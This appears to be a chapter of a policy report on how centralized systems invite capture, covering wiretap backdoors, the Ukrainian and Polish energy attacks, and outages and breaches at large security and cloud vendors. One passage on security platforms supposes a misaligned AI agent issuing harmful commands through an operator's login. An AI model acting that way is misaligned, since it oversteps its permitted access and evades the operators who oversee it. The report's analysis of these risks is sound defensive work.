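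It is established that a third party changed the constant and that whoever knew the matching e could read the traffic, but nobody has shown publicly whose traffic they read. The evidence for who made the change is weaker. Robertson (2021), in Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers and U.S. Role*, reported, partly from unnamed sources, that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon wanted it and that a Chinese group had made the change. Journalists had earlier reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA designed Dual EC to be breakable. If all of this is right, one government designed a weakness it could exploit, and another government altered it for its own use. However, there is no public proof that anyone ever held a secret number matching Juniper's original Q. The case is good evidence that intruders can repurpose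 a hidden weakness with a tiny edit, but it is poor evidence about wiretap laws because no law required Juniper to give anyone access.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The number of American companies known to be breached later rose to at least nine, and the hackers sought information about some 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and staff of Kamala Harris, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. A White House official said the hacking had possibly lasted one to two years, according to Nextgov's *At least 8 US carriers hit in Chinese telecom hacks, senior official says* (2024). Chinese officials have denied the allegations.

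According to a joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the hackers took call records of many customers, the private communications of a small number of people in government or politics, and information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The third item is the strongest public evidence that they got into the wiretap systems or obtained data from them.

In December 2024, a senior FBI official told reporters that the Salt Typhoon hackers had accessed the CALEA (wiretap) environment, but that it was not necessarily their entry point in every case (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). At two victims, forensic analysis showed that the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. Early coverage, such as Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024), had described the wiretap systems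 as the way in. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier guessed from the wording of the first news report that the attackers had gone through intermediary companies that handle wiretap requests for carriers (*China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, 2024).

At those two carriers, then, the intruders found the wiretap system after they had broken in. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Canadian senators in November 2026 that such systems were "an open door for foreign espionage", which goes further than the FBI's account supports. No one has shown publicly that the hackers used the interception function to record calls, as the Athens intruders did. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) still described the attackers' methods as undisclosed. Many of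 the breached machines had not kept adequate logs, so investigators may be unable to answer some of these questions.

The carriers would have suffered a serious breach even without CALEA. They keep call records to run their networks and send bills, and weak passwords and unpatched routers gave the hackers many ways in. The law added a store of information about whom the government was watching.

The public learned in November 2026 that officials had received a warning about the phone network years before. A report that CISA commissioned in June 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecommunications and called the situation "perilous", according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). CISA shared the report with federal agencies and members of Congress but refused to publish it, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center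 (EPIC) had to sue to get it. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards that would have prevented the Salt Typhoon hacks.

That is possible, but the report's warning was about Signaling System 7 and Diameter, the protocols that phone networks use to tell each other where to route calls and messages. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through these protocols, and one said they used Signaling System 7 only for some early reconnaissance. The report shows that officials knew the networks were weak and kept the details from the public, but not that anyone had warned them about this attack or the wiretap systems. Regulators later passed rules requiring carriers to secure their networks and certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risk, but Republican officials scrapped the rules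 in 2025. In September 2026, two senators introduced a bill that would make the new standards voluntary.

Attackers also target the agencies' own systems. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the FBI noticed abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and later classed the breach as a "major incident". The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. A breach at an agency can expose more targets than a breach at one carrier, because the agency may hold data from many carriers.

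### How often such systems fail

A list of known break-ins is a poor guide to how common break-ins are, because it leaves out both the break-ins nobody noticed and the systems nobody broke into. The Athens taps were discovered because the intruders made a mistake with text messages, and more careful intruders might still be undetected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand interception systems have each run for 20 years and that the public has learned of ten captures. The true rate is 0.1 percent per system per year if half of all captures become public, and 5 percent if only one in a hundred does. The lower rate might be tolerable, but at the higher rate most systems would probably have been captured at least once. The public record is consistent with both rates, and no public register lists how many such systems exist.

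Even the true rate would not show how much risk the access mechanism adds. To measure that, researchers would have to compare carriers that have wiretap systems with similar carriers that don't, but the law requires nearly all carriers to have one.

Testing the equipment avoids part of this problem, because testers can examine every device they receive, not only those that someone has attacked. When the NSA examined interception-ready phone switches that suppliers had submitted for Defense Department use, it found security problems in every one. This finding shows how common flaws were in those switches, but not how often anyone used them to break in.

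### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

The NSA's test results appear in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), the best-known technical case against exceptional access. Its 15 contributors include Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Susan Landau, Ronald Rivest and Schneier. They were responding to the American and British governments, which wanted access to encrypted messages and devices as well as phone calls. A wiretap system copies whatever passes through the network, but the copy is unreadable if the two phones encrypt the conversation end to end, so that only they hold the keys.

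They first argue that exceptional access conflicts with how good encryption now works. Modern messaging programs use a temporary key for each conversation or message and then delete it, so someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot read traffic they recorded last year. To satisfy a warrant for old messages, a provider would have to keep the keys or encrypt a copy of each one with a master key. Many systems also use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone with the key could forge messages as well as read them.

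The second premise is that complexity creates vulnerabilities. An access feature has to work with every other feature of a product and with every later update. Outsiders would find it harder to test because much of its use would be secret. Thousands of developers, many in small companies, would have to implement it correctly.

Third, the provider, the police or a third party would have to hold the credentials that unlock the data. An attacker who obtained them would have the same access as the government. Because the credentials would unlock so much data, capable attackers would spend heavily to get them.

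The fourth premise concerns jurisdiction. If a messaging service that operates in many countries builds access for American police, the Chinese government can demand the same. The company would then need some way to decide whose warrants to obey.

The group concluded from these premises that the proposals would seriously damage security, at a cost nobody could estimate. It asked governments to publish detailed technical requirements before seeking a law, so that experts could examine them.

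Athens and Salt Typhoon support the third premise, because in both cases the intruders went after access or information that the interception systems had concentrated. Juniper supports the second, because a software error had disabled the safeguard meant to make Dual EC harmless. None of the three cases tests the first premise, because ordinary phone calls were never encrypted end to end. Cryptographers have since proposed protocols that would split access among several parties or leave a public trace of each use. These protocols could weaken the third premise, but they would add to the complexity at issue in the second.

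The argument also leaves out the size of the risk. A government can accept that access makes systems less secure and still think the access is worth the added danger.

### The governments' case

Officials argue for access by citing crimes they say they cannot investigate without it. After the British tribunal ruling of November 2026, a government spokesperson said that terrorists, child abusers and organized crime groups could not be allowed to operate beyond the law, and that a judge can already authorize access to a suspect's home, parcels or car (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The comparison is fair about the judge's authority, but police can search one house without requiring builders to fit every house with a lock that police can open.

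Reliable counts of blocked investigations are scarce. The FBI told Congress that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 devices in one year. Barrett (2018) then revealed, in the *Washington Post* article *FBI repeatedly overstated encryption threat figures to Congress, public*, that the agency had counted many devices more than once and that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The corrected number is still large, but it doesn't measure how many cases failed for lack of the evidence on those devices. Investigators can often use other data. Apple, for instance, says it has provided data in response to more than 3,000 Canadian government requests.

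Governments also cite safeguards, such as Britain's requirement that a judicial commissioner approve an access order before it takes effect. Like the Canadian approvals for CSE's sensors, this requirement guards against misuse by the system's owner but not against someone else taking control of the system.

A third response is to promise that access will never weaken everyone's security. Australia's 2018 law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", and Canada's bill has a similar clause. Levy and Robinson (2018), two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, tried to show how this might work in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. They suggested that a provider could silently add a police officer to a suspect's encrypted chat, without creating a master key or breaking the encryption. This answers the first premise of *Keys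 Under Doormats* fairly well, because the service could still delete its temporary keys. It does less to answer the third, because the provider would need software that could add a hidden listener to any chat and stop the users' phones from reporting it. An intruder who captured that software could listen to anyone from then on.

### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In early 2025 journalists reported that Apple had received one. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025.

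Apple built no new access mechanism when it withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain. Users there went back to the standard arrangement, in which Apple holds the keys to their backups. But this creates a risk similar to that of a new access mechanism, since an intruder who reached those keys could read data that Advanced Data Protection would have kept safe.

Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, and the advocacy groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own case. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a mandate affecting Americans. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a second notice in September covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of this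 "change in circumstances", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026.

For almost two years the British government refused to say whether any notice existed. According to the November 19 judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), two American legislators wrote to the judges that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress. The judges ruled that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" and that confirming this would tell adversaries nothing new. They did not decide whether the notice is lawful. Both sides expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. When the first claim ended, Apple still did not offer Advanced Data Protection in Britain.

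The secrecy is a problem for security as well as for democratic control. *Keys Under Doormats* called for outside experts to examine each access proposal before it became law. Experts could not examine this order because the government would not confirm its terms or, until November, its existence.

### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's government wants a broader law, Bill C-22, which would let ministers require electronic service providers to build and maintain access capabilities. It would also make providers keep metadata, such as records of when and where people use a service, for up to six months. The House of Commons passed the bill on June 18, 2026, after finishing the committee stage, report stage and third reading in a single day, as Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026) documents.

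The government says that the bill requires no backdoors and that a provider may decline any demand that would introduce a systemic vulnerability. The strength of that protection depends on how the bill defines the term. Michael Geist, a law professor and persistent critic of the bill, reports that a Senate committee dropped a requirement that the risk be based on recognized international technical standards, but kept an exclusion for risks that affect only people subject to a warrant (Geist (2026), *Doubling Down on Metadata*). Apple's Erik Neuenschwander told the committee that "removing encryption from even one person puts everyone else at risk" (Blake (2026), *Apple and Google Tell Senators Why Canada’s Spy Bill Is a Bad Idea*).

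The two sides are measuring different risks. Reading one suspect's messages harms only the suspect and the people they write to, but maintaining software that could read anyone's messages exposes every user to whoever captures it. The exclusion makes sense if the law counts only the risk from each use. If officials apply it to the risk from having the capability, it could nullify the safeguard.

Requiring companies to retain metadata creates the same problem. Public Safety officials told senators that limiting the requirement to data that companies already collect "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". Companies would therefore have to create stores of records that do not exist today. Call records were the largest part of what Salt Typhoon took, and Hultquist warned the committee that gathering more such data in one place would attract spies and extortionists. Police witnesses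 nonetheless opposed both a shorter retention period and a rule that access requirements be necessary and proportionate.

On December 3, 2026, Canada's Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, just after rejecting, by 49 to 13, an amendment from Senator Yuen Pau Woo that would have barred orders to decrypt data or weaken end-to-end encryption. Senator Tony Dean, who opposed the amendment, called it another effort to erode powers the police had long sought. He also called it unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) recounts that when another senator asked whether both could be true, Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can." Supporters also noted that the bill's decryption clause follows CALEA, but CALEA covers telecommunications carriers and excludes electronic messaging services, which the Canadian bill includes.

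The bill is not yet law because the House of Commons still has to consider the Senate's amendments. The government supported eight of the eleven amendments that the committee adopted but opposed the most important one, which would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. The messaging service Signal has told committees of both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its encryption.

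## Attacks on Ukraine's remotely controlled power grid

Hackers captured control systems in Ukraine's power grid and used them to cut off electricity in December 2015 and again in December 2016. Capturing a control system lets an intruder operate equipment, which goes beyond the eavesdropping that a captured wiretap system allows. Investigators published detailed accounts of both attacks, which differed enough to be worth comparing.

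### What a control center does

Electricity leaves power plants on high-voltage transmission lines and reaches customers through lower-voltage distribution networks. It passes through substations, where circuit breakers connect and disconnect the lines. Opening a breaker cuts the power, as in a house. *CRASHOVERRIDE Analyzing the Threat to Electric Grid Operations*, a June 2017 report by the American industrial security company Dragos, explains that control centers manage the substations of a whole territory around the clock, balancing supply against demand and responding to faults. Operators send commands from their screens to a small computer at each substation, which opens and closes the breakers.

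Remote switching means a company doesn't have to keep staff at every substation. But the substation computer cannot identify the person at the keyboard in the control center, and it carries out any properly formed command that arrives through the right channel. An intruder at an operator's workstation can therefore issue the same commands as the operator, without needing to find a flaw in the breakers or the substation computers.

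### December 2015: people at the controls

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers struck three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. American officials interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organizations and concluded that several people had operated the breakers remotely. The companies believed the intruders had obtained valid logins beforehand. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* acknowledges that the officials could not review the technical evidence themselves. Stronger evidence comes from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center (E-ISAC) produced with the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Its investigators used malware samples and some control system logs as well as interviews,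 and they considered the attack confirmed.

The attackers had probably been in the companies' office networks for more than six months. They got in by emailing staff infected Word and Excel files, stole passwords, and used the companies' remote-access connections to reach the control systems. On the day of the attack, they locked the operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers with the operators' own software. The attackers had used malware to get in and to slow the recovery, but E-ISAC found that none of it could have caused the outage, contrary to early reports.

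E-ISAC counted at least 27 substations taken offline and suspected that the true number was higher. CyOTE, an American program that studies attacks on industrial systems, puts the number at more than 50 in its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). The attackers also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers again from the control center. Staff restored power by hand within about six hours, though Dragos reports that some locations had no automated control for about a year.

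The outage was small for a country of Ukraine's size, and E-ISAC rated its effect on the national power system as low. In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

### December 2016: software at the controls

A year later, on the night of December 17, a single transmission substation near Kyiv lost power. The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, said the outage cut 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the capital's nighttime consumption (IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*). Engineers fully restored power in an hour and a quarter (Security Affairs' *A new Ukraine power outage may have been caused by hackers*).

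This time a program sent the commands to the breakers. In *Anatomy of an attack* (2018), Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, reconstructed the intrusion from logs and recovered files. The attackers were in the office network by October 2016 at the latest. In early December they entered the control network through a machine connected to both networks. They then installed the program, known as Crashoverride or Industroyer, which waited until a preset time to send the commands. Almost everything before that last step was ordinary hacking with stolen passwords and standard administration tools. Slowik thought even a junior security tester would have recognized the techniques.

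In 2015 the attackers needed several people working at once, and they had to learn three different control systems because each company used its own. The program used in 2016 contained much of that knowledge. It could issue commands in several standard formats for grid equipment, so it was not tied to one manufacturer. Dragos judged that attackers could run it at many sites simultaneously, causing outages of hours or possibly a few days. But it still had to be adapted to each site's equipment. On the one night it was used, it caused a much shorter outage than the manual attack had, though a single attempt is too few to show that automation works worse.

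The 2016 attack also shows the risk of sending a large amount of electricity through one substation. The attackers cut 200 megawatts at a single large site, whereas the first attackers had opened breakers at dozens of small substations. Dividing the control center among several organizations would not have changed how much electricity flowed through that site.

The attackers may have planned more than a short outage. The program included a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that detect faults and isolate equipment before it is damaged. In a later reassessment, Dragos argued that the attackers meant to interrupt the power first and then disable the relays, which could have led to physical destruction. The tool failed, and their intentions are inferred from the software and the order of events. Marina Krotofil of Honeywell, an investigator, had expressed a compatible view much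 earlier, saying in January 2017 that the attackers had "actually attacked more but couldn't achieve all their goals" (Lincoln Daily News' *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*). If Dragos is right, the attack was much more dangerous than the short outage suggests, because replacing a damaged transformer takes far longer than closing a breaker.

### Central switching and weak separation

Both attacks depended on central switching and on poor separation between office and control networks. Central switching made one workstation enough to black out many places, and E-ISAC thought the three companies hit in 2015 were attractive targets because they could open breakers remotely at many substations. But the attackers reached those controls only because the barriers were weak. The remote-access connections apparently required just a password, the firewall let outsiders administer machines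 inside, and nobody seems to have been monitoring the control network for intruders.

Better separation would probably have stopped these attacks, or at least made them much harder, but it could not have removed the risk entirely. CISA recommends hardware that lets measurements leave a control network but allows nothing back in, which works well for people who only need to monitor the system. A company that wants to switch breakers remotely must leave some route open for commands, which an intruder may find.

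A company can also limit what each workstation can do. E-ISAC suggests letting one operator's station control only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, so an intruder who took over one station could black out at most half the territory. The company would keep its control center and most of the convenience of running the grid from there. E-ISAC expects attackers to respond by bypassing the workstation and sending commands directly to the substations, so the substations would also have to check that commands came from an authorized machine.

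Using different suppliers gave the Ukrainian companies little protection, because the attackers put in the time and skill needed to learn all three control systems. Having separate companies may have helped, since capturing one company's controls gave access only to its own service area. We can't tell from these attacks whether a single national center would have been defended well enough to make up for the larger area an attacker could reach through it.

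### Poland's dispersed power plants

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. Marcin Dudek, the head of the team, knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country (SecurityWeek).

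The attackers got into the substations that connect individual farms to the grid, rather than a grid control center. Although the farms were dispersed, they all had the same make of firewall, with remote access that was open to the internet and needed only a password. Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had its factory passwords. CERT Polska learned that companies in the industry often reuse accounts at many sites, so a single stolen login could have opened several of them. It could not confirm this because the attackers had erased the firewalls' logs.

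The operator computers at some farms had the same default password, which the attackers used to get in and destroy data. Where the password was different, they tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. This is direct evidence that shared settings, not just shared products, can make separate sites fail together.

Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. Although the sites were nearly identical, dispersal limited the harm because each supplied so little of the country's power. An attack on several hundred farms with the same settings might destabilize the grid.

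The large heat plant managed its Windows computers centrally, which let the attackers reach many of them at once. After months in the plant's network, they obtained administrator accounts and used the plant's own system for distributing settings to send out a program that destroys files. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the program on more than 100 computers where it was already running. The attackers also overwrote parts of a server's disks by another method, but customers did not lose heating. CERT Polska believes that an AI language model largely wrote the file-destroying script used against the manufacturer. The script's method of overwriting files was meant to save time but was slower in practice than overwriting them completely.

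In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed an attack on a second, smaller heat plant serving about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached it from a wind farm they had broken into. Both sites had devices on a private mobile network managed by a distribution grid operator, where any device could contact any other. This let the attackers search the network for other targets, and they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. They stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but staff responded quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity.

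The grid operator's security rule allowed its systems to communicate with the farms' control equipment only through a restricted type of link, which made it harder to attack the operator from a farm. But nobody had set a rule for the mobile router's administration page, and the attackers went through the router. CERT Polska surveyed other organizations that used private mobile networks and found that the same open configuration was common in Poland. It believes the problem is also widespread abroad.

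Central reporting helped investigators discover the second attack. Maintenance was under way at the plant, so its staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake, and they told CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska suspected sabotage because it already knew about similar events elsewhere.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible for the Polish attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of the group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Krychkovska (2026), in *Poland believes Russian intelligence hackers were behind cyberattacks on country's energy facilities*, relays a Reuters report linking this finding to Russia's domestic intelligence service. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* instead attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to Electrum, the group Dragos holds responsible for the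 2016 attack in Ukraine. CERT Polska considered the similarities to Electrum's tools too weak to establish who was responsible. Dragos presents the Polish attack as a change of approach, from central targets to the many small sites at the edge of the grid. If CERT Polska's attribution is correct, the change may instead reflect a different group's choice of targets.

### Security platforms as control rooms

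A security platform that can isolate computers or block addresses for its members resembles a grid control center. When an intruder or a misaligned AI agent uses an operator's login, its orders are hard to recognize as an attack because they come from approved software. E-ISAC pointed out that, for the same reason, allowing only approved programs to run would not have prevented the 2015 blackout.

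The Polish case is an example of pooling information without pooling the power to act. CERT Polska connected the incidents by collecting reports and did not need control of anyone's turbines. An intruder who took over such a center could steal or falsify information but could not shut anything down directly. Where a center needs to act, its owner can allow each operator or agent to act on only some of the members, as E-ISAC proposed for breakers. Members can also set their own equipment to reject extreme commands, such as one to disconnect most of a hospital's computers at once. CISA advises industrial companies to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", and a hospital could prepare in the same way for a security platform that starts isolating healthy machines.

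The comparison with security platforms has limits. A blackout is obvious within seconds, whereas an intruder who stops a security platform from reporting one kind of attack may go unnoticed for months. Power companies could also reverse the switching, but nobody can take back emails an intruder has copied. Losing control of the grid is more dangerous in one respect, because replacing a destroyed transformer is much harder than unblocking an address.

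The greatest difference is how far an attack can reach. Each Ukrainian distribution company's controls covered one region, and attackers who had mastered one company's system had to learn another to attack the next. A security platform that runs the same software for thousands of customers in many countries has neither limit.

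## Cloud platforms and security vendors that defend whole countries

A few private companies, most of them American, provide much of the cyberdefense for the world's hospitals, banks and ministries. They see attacks on thousands of customers and can send a fix to all of them within minutes. Since 2020, intruders have taken control of systems at two major suppliers, and ordinary mistakes at others have caused some of the largest computer outages on record. These outages show how far a supplier's commands reach, but not how hard it would be for an intruder to issue them.

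### Why the products need so much access

Endpoint security software runs on each laptop and server, records what other programs do, and stops those that behave like an attack. On Windows, vendors usually put part of it in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), they do this because kernel code can see activity across the whole system, can start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs, and is hard to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator privileges. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows expert, told CIO Dive that kernel code can also stop a new program before it does anything, whereas ordinary software learns of the program only afterwards. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas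 Windows can restart an ordinary program that fails.

Cloud identity services control who can log in. An employee proves who she is once, and the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. An application such as email checks the signature and never needs her password. One login can then open many applications, and the provider can block a stolen account in all of them. But anyone who obtains the signing key can forge a token for any user.

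Automatic updates let a vendor change what is running on its customers' machines. The vendor signs a new program or set of attack patterns, and each machine downloads it, checks the signature and installs it with whatever privileges the product already has. A valid signature proves that the file came from the vendor's systems, but not that the vendor meant to send it or that it works.

### SolarWinds and the stolen Microsoft key

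The Russian hackers who corrupted SolarWinds' Orion software exploited this limit of signatures. They broke into the system that turned the company's source code into finished programs and added a back door before SolarWinds signed the result. From March 2020, about 18,000 customers installed a correctly signed update that contained the hackers' code. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers, who then chose which networks to explore. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to compromise, fewer than 1 percent of the customers who had installed the back door.

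In some of these networks, the hackers stole the key that the organization's own login server used to sign tokens. Each key gave access to one organization, but in 2023 a Chinese group used a key that gave access to far more.

A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations and into 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up in 2022. The review found that the hackers had forged tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

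That key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place and had not properly updated the software meant to distinguish them, so business mail servers accepted both. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021, but its staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped that year to avoid another outage after the procedure contributed to a major one. The old key therefore stayed valid, and Microsoft had no alarm to flag the age of its remaining keys. The board concluded that the key gave the hackers access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

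The State Department's security team discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through an alert the team had written itself and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium license. Only Microsoft, however, could cancel the key. It did so in late June, once it understood the problem, and this appears to have cut the hackers off everywhere, because they almost immediately started trying to trick their former victims into giving up passwords. Microsoft was also the only one able to identify most of the victims, but it could not easily have detected the break-in as the department did.

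Nine months later Microsoft had drawn up 46 theories of how the hackers got the key and confirmed none. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023, realized soon afterwards that this was wrong, and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also found that other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, so part of the blame lies with Microsoft's choices rather than with central identity services in general. Joyce (2024), writing as a board member in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with significant efforts to improve its security.

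### Accidents at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells an endpoint security product, Falcon, to many large organizations. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows machines and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file crashed about 8.5 million machines.

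CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why an update to Falcon crashed Windows machines on July 19. Falcon compares activity on a machine with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. One type of pattern, introduced in February 2024, had 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble at first because the early patterns and the tests all left the 21st field as a wildcard that matched anything. The July 19 update included a pattern that required a specific match in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the update because it assumed that Falcon would have 21 values.

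Customers could already choose to run a version of Falcon one or two releases old, as CrowdStrike (2024) noted after the crash. This didn't help, because the patterns were delivered separately and went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. About 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by July 29. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

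CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. Delta Air Lines estimated its own losses at $500 million, according to The Hacker News (2024), and blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The two companies replied that Delta had turned down their offers of on-site help and that its problems might go well beyond the faulty update. If they are right, Delta's difficulty in recovering caused some of the damage.

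An intruder who wanted to cause such a crash would first have to get into CrowdStrike's systems, and the outage is no evidence of how difficult that is. An intruder could also do more harm than the outage did, depending on what they controlled. The file contained configuration data, and CrowdStrike says the fault let Falcon read the wrong memory but not write to memory at will. Someone who controlled only such files could perhaps crash machines or make Falcon ignore a particular attack, but someone who controlled new versions of Falcon could run their own code in the kernel of every machine that installed one.

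CrowdStrike now releases new patterns in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers decide when to receive them. Releasing in stages protects better against accidents than against capture. Engineers can stop a release if the first machines crash, but the SolarWinds back door did nothing visible for days and might have passed every stage.

Microsoft is also working with about a dozen vendors to move security software out of the kernel. CIO Dive reports that this could take years and may never be complete. A faulty update to software outside the kernel would do less damage, but malware could more easily switch that software off.

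Cloudflare, which filters attacks and unwanted automated traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, had a similar accident on November 18, 2025. Its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused duplicate entries in a file the company uses to recognize bots. The file doubled in size and spread across Cloudflare's network within minutes. The software that read it crashed because the file was too big. X, ChatGPT and many other sites had serious problems for about three hours, and Cloudflare needed almost six to recover fully. Its staff initially suspected an attack. Some customers got back online sooner by routing visitors around Cloudflare, but this left their sites without its protection. An attacker who could cause such an outage might do so to remove that protection.

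### What customers get in return

Ukraine's experience in 2022 is strong evidence in favor of large cloud providers. Ukrainian law had required government agencies to keep much of their data inside the country. On February 17, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the law to let agencies use foreign clouds. Amazon brought in portable storage devices, Ukrainian officials filled them with property, tax and population records, and the company copied the contents to data centers abroad. By the end of the year it had moved about 10 petabytes. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike had targeted a government data center, and that within ten weeks Ukraine had moved many of its central government's most important systems to the cloud.

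Ukraine stored copies of its data in several countries so that the data could survive a missile strike on a building in Kyiv, but this put a few foreign companies in control of the machines that held it. That was a sensible tradeoff for a country under bombardment, though someone could still steal the data from a provider, or a provider could cut off access. Most of the details come from the companies, which provided much of the help for free and benefited from the publicity.

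Central vendors can also respond quickly. Hours before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft detected new destructive malware aimed at the country. Microsoft says it wrote patterns to recognize the malware and added them to its antivirus service within three hours. Releasing updates in stages slows the response somewhat, so a vendor has to judge each time whether a bad update or a late one is more dangerous.

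The alternative for many small organizations is to protect themselves, and an attack in early 2021 shows the risk. Chinese hackers, and soon many others, exploited flaws in the version of Microsoft's Exchange mail software that organizations run on their own servers. Microsoft released fixes on March 2, but each organization had to install them, and by one widely cited estimate hackers broke into at least 30,000 organizations in the United States alone, many of them small businesses and local governments. Microsoft's cloud version, Exchange Online, did not have the flaws. In April the FBI got a court's permission to delete the hackers' back doors from hundreds of private servers whose owners had not removed them.

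Two years later Storm-0558 broke into Exchange Online and entered 22 organizations, far fewer than the 30,000 in 2021. But the hackers could have chosen almost any customer, and they chose people who managed American policy toward China. Two incidents with different attackers and aims can't establish a rate, but they fit the earlier comparison of one hub with ten regional defenses. Few of the small organizations breached in 2021 could have written an alert like the State Department's, so relying on local vigilance would mainly protect organizations that can afford to monitor their own systems.

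### How concentrated the market is

According to the research firm Synergy, Amazon had about 30 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, Microsoft about 20 percent and Google about 13 percent. The endpoint security market is somewhat less concentrated. The research firm IDC estimated that the largest vendor, Microsoft, had about a quarter of it in 2023. Tony Anscombe of ESET, one of the dozen or so security vendors helping to redesign Windows, says that together these vendors hold "a significant majority of the market share".

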